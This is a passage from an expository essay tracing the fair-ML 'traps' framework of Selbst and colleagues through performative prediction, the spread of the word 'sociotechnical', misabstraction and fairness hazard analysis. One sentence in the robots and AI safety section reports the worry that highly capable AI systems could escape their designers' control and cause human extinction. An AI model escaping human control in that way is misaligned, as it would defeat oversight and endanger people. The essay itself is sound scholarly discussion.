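Computer scientists have also tried to put ripple effects into mathematics. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt study predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, D, whatever model someone uses. Perdomo and colleagues instead evaluate a model by its "performative risk":

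PR(θ) = E over Z drawn from D(θ) of loss(Z; θ)

θ stands for the model's settings, Z is a case (the facts about a person and the outcome), the loss measures how bad the prediction is, and E means the average. The important change is that θ appears twice, because the model determines both the predictions and, through people's reactions, the data on which those predictions will be tested.

Suppose a bank predicts a single default rate for all its borrowers and charges more interest when the prediction is higher. Higher interest causes more defaults, so the actual default rate is 10% plus half the predicted rate. If the bank predicts 10%, it observes 15%. After retraining the model, it predicts 15% and observes 17.5%. The predictions eventually settle at 20%, where they match the observed rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model "performatively stable", because retraining on the data it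 produces doesn't change it.

A stable model isn't always the best one. With squared error as the loss, the stable prediction of 20% has an average loss of 0.16 per borrower. If the bank predicted that nobody would default, only 10% of borrowers would, and the average loss would be 0.10. The prediction of zero is wrong about the default rate, but it leads to cheaper loans and fewer defaults. An analyst who only checked whether predictions matched outcomes would prefer the 20% prediction, even though twice as many borrowers default under it.

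Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how much the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. In the bank example, ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1, so the predictions settle. If each extra percentage point in the predicted default rate raised the actual default rate by one point, every round of retraining would add another 10 points until the prediction reached 100%.

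This is a good model of reactivity. D(θ) can represent defendants who change their answers or borrowers who default because their loans cost more. It can also include a judge's response, as long as the response shows up in the data. But someone has to measure how the data change with the model, which usually requires a trial like Dane County's. The original version also assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use, but judges in Kentucky and Virginia changed their behaviour over time while the tool stayed much the same.

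The formula doesn't represent a change in values either, because the loss stays fixed. If judges stop caring about rehabilitation, or a new government wants more people in jail, the loss itself changes. Performative risk could also be low whether or not technicians had lost authority to radiologists.

### The solutionism trap

Even a perfect model of ripple effects would rest on the assumption that there will be a tool. Selbst and colleagues define the solutionism trap as a failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. Fair-ML researchers can improve a model by including more of its social setting, but if they always begin with the technology, they never ask whether anyone should build it.

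Selbst and colleagues think further modelling will fail in two situations. The first is when people disagree about what fairness requires, or their views are changing, because a model needs a fixed definition and "Code calcifies". The second is when the social system is too complex to model with the information and computing power available. Nobody can reliably predict how local politics will change, for instance, or measure everything that matters about human psychology. Selbst and colleagues say that when important information is missing, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better. They don't provide evidence for this, and many useful models leave out a great deal. More modestly, they advise studying what might happen before using the tool, especially when people's freedom is at stake.

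A fairness metric can make it easier to skip that study. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that companies can keep using a model as before, choose one measure of equality between groups that it satisfies, and present the result as a certificate of fairness, which shields them from criticism. Their example is Pymetrics, a hiring platform that described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of one metric, equal selection rates. Fazelpour and Lipton partly blame researchers who call such metrics "definitions of fairness". They still consider the metrics useful for finding disparities that need investigation, and they want evaluations to cover a tool's effects on the whole system over time.

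The obvious objection to the charge of solutionism is that judges will make decisions with or without a tool. Stevenson and Doleac cite substantial evidence of racial bias in human predictions, and argue that a score's effect on bias depends on what the score replaces. They also cite a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which using an algorithm to decide pretrial detention reduced crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population, and racial disparities could fall as well. If those gains are available, a researcher who declines to build the tool leaves people in jail unnecessarily.

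This objection works against anyone who treats the absence of a tool as neutral. It doesn't refute Selbst and colleagues, who explicitly want researchers to compare a proposed tool with existing human practice. The simulated gains also depend on an algorithm replacing the judge. In Virginia, judges kept the final decision and the expected benefits didn't appear, and in Dane County the PSA alone did worse than the judge. Neither result rules out a better tool, but a simulation can't settle whether one would help in practice.

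Selbst and colleagues also ask for a comparison with policies that make the tool unnecessary, such as a presumption of release for everyone charged with a nonviolent crime. Crime is hard to predict, which strengthens the case for such policies. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model from the Virginia data and found that even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Their model and the official score could still sort many defendants by risk, however. A presumption of release also has ripple effects, because judges may find ways around it, so a fair comparison would test the legal reform as strictly as the software.

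### Checking a proposed tool

Selbst and colleagues suggest considering the traps in roughly the reverse of the order they present them, starting with solutionism. They allow researchers to go ahead at any point if they publish what they found about all five traps as limitations of the work. They don't set a threshold for going ahead, but their questions imply reasons to stop.

The developer would begin with solutionism and ask whether the county needs a score at all. If a presumption of release would reduce detention as much as a score would, with less risk of unfairness, the project should stop. Some legislatures require risk assessments, as Pennsylvania did for sentencing, so the county may have no choice. In that case, the developer would go on to the other traps.

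To check for ripple effects, the developer would consult people who know the court and run a pilot study of how judges respond. The project should stop if the score moves the court away from its goal, for example if judges detain more people with high scores but don't release more people with low ones. A result like Dane County's, with no improvement in accuracy and almost no change in releases, would also be a good reason to stop. This check is hard to separate from the choice about solutionism, because comparing the score with other policies requires some evidence of how judges will use it. A county can get that evidence by testing an existing score before paying for a new one.

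To avoid the formalism trap, the developer would ask defendants, defence lawyers and advocacy groups what a fair bail hearing requires. If defendants must be able to challenge the score but the vendor won't explain how it works, the project should stop. It should also stop if the people affected reject every proposed metric as a description of fairness.

Portability requires checking whether the tool's assumptions hold in this county. A score built elsewhere might assume that the court sends reminders before hearings, or that judges can choose supervised release. If those assumptions are false and the developer can't adapt the score, the county shouldn't use it.

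The framing trap comes last. To avoid it, the developer has to test the judge's decisions as well as the scores. If the court won't share records of those decisions, the developer shouldn't claim that the system is fair, because nobody can check that claim.

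## How the traps and the word "sociotechnical" spread

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" had 1,384 citations as of 18 July 2026, according to OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly papers. Yearly citations rose from 35 in 2019 to 262 in 2025, and the 2026 count had already reached 267 by that date.

Citations show that people paid attention to the paper, but not that it made "sociotechnical" a standard word in AI ethics. People may have learned the word elsewhere, and some of the increase in citations probably comes from the growth of AI research in general. A better test would be to count how often the word appeared in the conference's papers before and after January 2019. Even a sharp rise would be hard to attribute to the paper, because the organisers were already using the word for their 2019 meeting.

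Even writers close to the paper trace the word to other sources. Chen and Metcalf wrote their guide for policymakers at Data & Society, the institute that boyd founded, and thank boyd for comments on a draft. Their history of the word omits the 2019 paper, which they cite only in a footnote to support their advice that policymakers should consider the "non-technical" parts of a system.

The paper may well have helped spread the word "sociotechnical", which was already becoming more common, but this evidence doesn't show how much it contributed. The spread of the five traps is easier to trace because their names are distinctive and people who use them usually name the source.

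### Robots and AI safety

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) extended the traps to two neighbouring fields. One was AI safety, where they saw the central worry as very capable AI systems escaping their designers' control and causing human extinction. The other was "human-in-the-loop autonomy", their name for research on robots, self-driving cars and automated infrastructure that have to work around people. The main worry there is accidents, whereas in fair-ML it is inequality. They too drew on an older source for the word, taking the phrase "sociotechnical gap" from a 2000 paper by Mark Ackerman. The phrase means the distance between the social outcome designers want and what their technical methods achieve.

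According to Andrus and colleagues, all three fields began as attempts to escape a framing trap. Robotics researchers, for example, added human behaviour to their models. A self-driving car changing lanes might plan for other drivers' likely reactions, with a separate safety rule that takes over if they do something unexpected. But Andrus and colleagues think the frame is often still too small. Engineers may add self-driving cars' effect on traffic to a model as another variable, without asking whether such cars should become the main way people travel.

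The formalism trap is slightly different for robots. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a robot will stay within safe limits, but the people around it may care more about whether they can predict what it will do.

These illustrations are brief and not backed by case studies. They make it plausible that the traps apply outside fair-ML, since an engineer can draw a system's boundary too narrowly when studying safety as well as fairness. But they don't show that knowing the traps would help an engineer build a better robot. Andrus and colleagues themselves think awareness of the traps may make researchers more cautious but won't give them the tools to anticipate what will go wrong. They suggest training graduate students in something like a legal or medical clinic, where students would work with clients over a long period under a professor's supervision.

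### Advice for data scientists

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, includes the traps in an online toolkit for data scientists. Nolan's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* repeats the definitions from the 2019 paper and adds a few questions to each. Some of these questions are useful to ask before a launch, such as what recourse people have if the system produces an unfair decision about them.

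Nolan's questions about framing and solutionism, though, are narrower than the traps themselves. For framing, Nolan asks whether the outcome variable is a proxy for the real goal and whether there is evidence of bias in it. Selbst and colleagues would place both questions in the data frame, which leaves out the people who act on the prediction. For solutionism, Nolan asks which values the technology will elevate and which "might take a back seat", but this is a question about ripple effects. None of the questions is about whether the team should build the system at all, which was the point of the solutionism trap.

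Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the user guide for Microsoft's toolkit, stays closer to the original. It lists the traps in reverse order, starting with solutionism, and gives new examples. After a bank introduces a credit score, its loan officers may talk less to clients and colleagues because they assume the score is good enough. A model that screens applicants for nursing jobs may not suit jobs in information technology, which require different skills and have a different mix of men and women. The guide also warns users that their case may have no suitable fairness metric.

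The same page gives formulas for demographic parity and equalized odds, and cites Agarwal and colleagues, whose "fair wrapper" Selbst and colleagues had criticised. The guide connects the formulas to the warnings through the work of Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who treat fairness as something nobody can observe directly, like a teacher's effectiveness, and a metric as one attempt to measure it. Users can then ask whether people where the system is used agree on what fairness means, whether the metric captures it, and what happens once an organisation relies on the measurement.

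This gives data scientists something more definite to do about the formalism trap than beware of it. Many users may not do it, though, since many of Deng and colleagues' participants just copied code from the tutorials.

### Standards and laws

Fairlearn calls machine-learning systems in the real world "inherently sociotechnical". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had adopted the idea by March 2022, when Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that the agency's work on AI bias rests on a "socio-technical perspective". According to FedScoop's *NIST takes socio-technical approach to AI bias en route to management standard*, this was the first document in which NIST consistently treated AI systems as socio-technical. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, as Chen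 and Metcalf quote it, calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature".

Schwartz and colleagues argue, much as Selbst and colleagues did in 2019, that efforts to reduce bias concentrate on data and algorithms and overlook its human and institutional sources. Vassilev told FedScoop that people expect a human reviewer to fix a biased system, but that nobody knows whether the reviewer's biases and the system's weaken or strengthen each other. Selbst and colleagues gave a similar reason for modelling the judge along with the risk score.

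But the idea could have reached NIST in several ways. The document drew on a literature review, a workshop, public comments on a draft, and conversations with experts on AI bias, fairness and socio-technical systems. Cynthia Khoo of the Georgetown Law Center on Privacy & Technology was among the experts who used the public comments to urge NIST to warn against treating AI as a quick fix for complex problems. NIST also spells "socio-technical" with a hyphen, which Chen and Metcalf associate more with management research than with science and technology studies, though the spelling is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

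The word "sociotechnical" has spread less in binding law than in NIST's voluntary guidance. During negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, two European Parliament committees proposed that AI standards take account of a system's "democratic and sociotechnical aspects". Chen and Metcalf report that the proposal failed and that the final text concentrates on technical standards.

### A popular word with an unclear meaning

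Governments and companies have often used "sociotechnical" without explaining it. Chen and Metcalf cite the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which leaves the word undefined. Others define it as "the interaction between technology and society", which Chen and Metcalf call accurate but banal. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have used the word to describe some of their work. Chen and Metcalf also suspect that some technologists use it to set aside difficult social problems as outside an engineer's job, whereas Selbst and colleagues had used it to argue that such problems are part of that job.

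Chen and Metcalf want people to use "sociotechnical" for a method of explaining a technology's results by looking at how people and machines work together. One of their examples is SepsisWatch, a machine-learning program at Duke University Hospital that helps staff identify sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. The designers had planned around doctors' expertise and hadn't considered that nurses and technicians would do most of the work of dealing with the program and interpreting its output. The program was effective partly because those staff found new ways of working that repaired the disruption it caused, which a test of its predictions alone would not have shown.

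Another example resembles the solutionism trap. In 2016, American lawmakers tried to reduce fraud and waste in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, by requiring home health aides paid through it to log their activities in an app that tracked their location. But much of an aide's work doesn't divide into separate tasks that an app can record, and many aides felt burdened and watched. Chen and Metcalf think lawmakers should have first considered whether a surveillance app was appropriate.

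Chen and Metcalf also use "sociotechnical" more broadly than the 2019 paper does. Selbst and colleagues mainly wanted to include the people and institutions that act on a prediction. Chen and Metcalf include the people whose work makes a model possible, such as workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for an OpenAI contractor so that OpenAI could filter such material out of a chatbot's answers. On this view, a system could be unfair even if its model's scores were fair to everyone scored.

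Mehrotra and colleagues have tried to sort the meanings of "sociotechnical" more systematically. In October 2024 they searched three databases for research on sociotechnical AI, with no limit on dates, and found 1,525 articles before screening out irrelevant ones. This count therefore doesn't show when the word became common.

In their early reading, they distinguish three uses of "sociotechnical". Instrumental use makes a technical product look responsible, for example by adding a checklist of social issues at the end of development. Implementation-oriented work tries to change how people build and test systems, such as by involving affected people in the design. Critical work examines whose knowledge and interests a system serves, and often looks at labour and the extraction of natural resources.

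The categories are helpful, but real cases can be hard to place. Nolan's questions for UNICEF are a checklist, but they look like a sincere attempt to change how people work. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the terminology has become "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow", but they don't say how many articles fall into each category, so their conclusion is more an impression than a measurement. Their list of what a sociotechnical account of AI should cover includes power, infrastructure, affected communities and human-computer interaction, which will be hard to combine into one precise meaning.

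### Misabstraction

Three of the same researchers also worked on the 2019 paper's most direct successor, *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025). It builds on the five traps but points out that engineers aren't the only people who abstract. Institutions couldn't function if people didn't leave things out, so the useful question is which omissions do damage. For example, a data scientist and a caseworker at an employment office know different parts of the same system, and neither can learn everything the other knows. A good explanation of the model's output can still give both of them enough to do their jobs.

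De Troya and colleagues use "misabstraction" to mean a simplified description that leaves out critical context and causes trouble when people use the resulting design. To look for misabstractions, they divide the sociotechnical frame of Selbst and colleagues into three. The operational frame covers the people who use and oversee the tool, such as caseworkers. The organisational frame covers management, contracts, training and complaints procedures. The institutional frame covers laws, standards and unwritten norms. They keep a separate algorithmic frame for the model, its data and its performance measures.

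They tried this on a tender, the set of documents with which a public body invites companies to bid for a contract. UWV, the Dutch public employment service, wanted software to match jobseekers with vacancies by their skills. De Troya and colleagues analysed the six documents that described the system's requirements, using five steps. The missing performance criteria show how the steps work:

1. Choose a frame. Here it is the algorithmic frame.
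2. Find a factor that the description omits. UWV wrote that standardised data would improve the results, but it set no metric and no minimum level of quality.
3. Work out how the designers' understanding will differ from conditions on the ground. The supplier won't know what quality UWV expects.
4. Identify the limitation this creates. The supplier could fulfil the contract with software that gives poor recommendations, or good ones only to some groups.
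5. Trace the consequences, including those in other frames. Some jobseekers could miss suitable jobs, and nobody would be required to compare results between groups.

The other frames had gaps too. UWV wanted caseworkers to send the supplier feedback on the matches, but didn't make clear whether caseworkers could see why the software had made each match. It specified no way for jobseekers to complain about the system, and it referred to privacy law but not to non-discrimination law. De Troya and colleagues argue that such gaps can make each other worse. For instance, if caseworkers send no feedback because they can't interpret the matches, developers may conclude that the system is working well.

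Nobody had built the system when De Troya and colleagues wrote, so these harms are all projections. UWV has to obey non-discrimination law whatever it puts in a tender, and they concede that it may already have a complaints procedure. Their definition also makes misabstraction hard to prove in advance, because an omission counts only if it causes trouble in use. Still, UWV set out detailed requirements for privacy and security but none for discrimination, which is a good reason to ask questions before signing a contract.

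The case also exposes a weakness in the remedy for the framing trap. The tender includes both a technical and a social element, as that remedy requires: the matching software and the caseworkers' feedback. It still has all these gaps. De Troya and colleagues don't fully solve the problem either. They admit that their method may miss some factors, and someone who knows the setting still has to judge which missing factors are critical.

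### Fairness Hazard Analysis

In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) developed a more detailed procedure and tried it in two working organisations. They cite the 2019 paper for the point that unfair treatment can come from organisational practices and human decisions as well as from AI. The procedure comes from safety engineering, where analysts look for conditions that could lead to an accident before one happens.

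The analysts first map a process and the people and software involved in it. They then look for "fairness hazards", conditions that could lead to unfair treatment, and rate each by its impact and likelihood. A high-impact hazard is a medium risk if it is rare and a high risk if it is likely. The analysts propose a change to the process for each hazard. They also record well-justified differences in treatment, so that it is clear later that these were intentional.

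Broccia and colleagues applied this to hiring at a machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and a Swiss university school with about 150. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer, affecting about 27% of the steps and other elements in its hiring process, and 14 at the school, affecting about 17%. Only four of the 29 hazards involve AI, so an audit of the AI tools alone would have missed most of them. In one of the four, a candidate gains an advantage by preparing with the same language model that the school uses to write interview questions. More typical hazards are job descriptions tailored to a favoured candidate, tired reviewers, and senior committee members who dominate the discussion.

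Two researchers searched for hazards separately, then compared notes. Both had found 7 of the 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 6 of the 14 at the school, and after discussion they kept all the others. Working alone, either researcher would have missed between two and six hazards in each organisation. One had led the development of the method, so a newcomer might miss more.

Human resources staff at both organisations found most of the hazards realistic, but they also corrected the analysis. The researchers had written that nobody at the school was responsible for checking the hiring process, and a manager there replied that this was her job. The staff also mentioned informal arrangements that the diagram left out, which one of them called the "messy world around these processes". People can fall into the framing trap even when they are trying to avoid it, because a diagram of an institution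 is also an abstraction. At the manufacturer, the director agreed that the format of a CV could influence reviewers but rejected a standard application template as too impersonal.

Only three staff members judged the results, and no job applicants took part, although Selbst and colleagues had wanted to include people who are usually absent from such discussions. Neither organisation tested the proposed changes during the study. The study therefore shows that researchers can carry out this kind of analysis in a real workplace and that staff find it useful. Finding out whether it makes hiring fairer would require putting the changes into practice and comparing decisions made with and without them, as researchers did with the risk score in Dane County.
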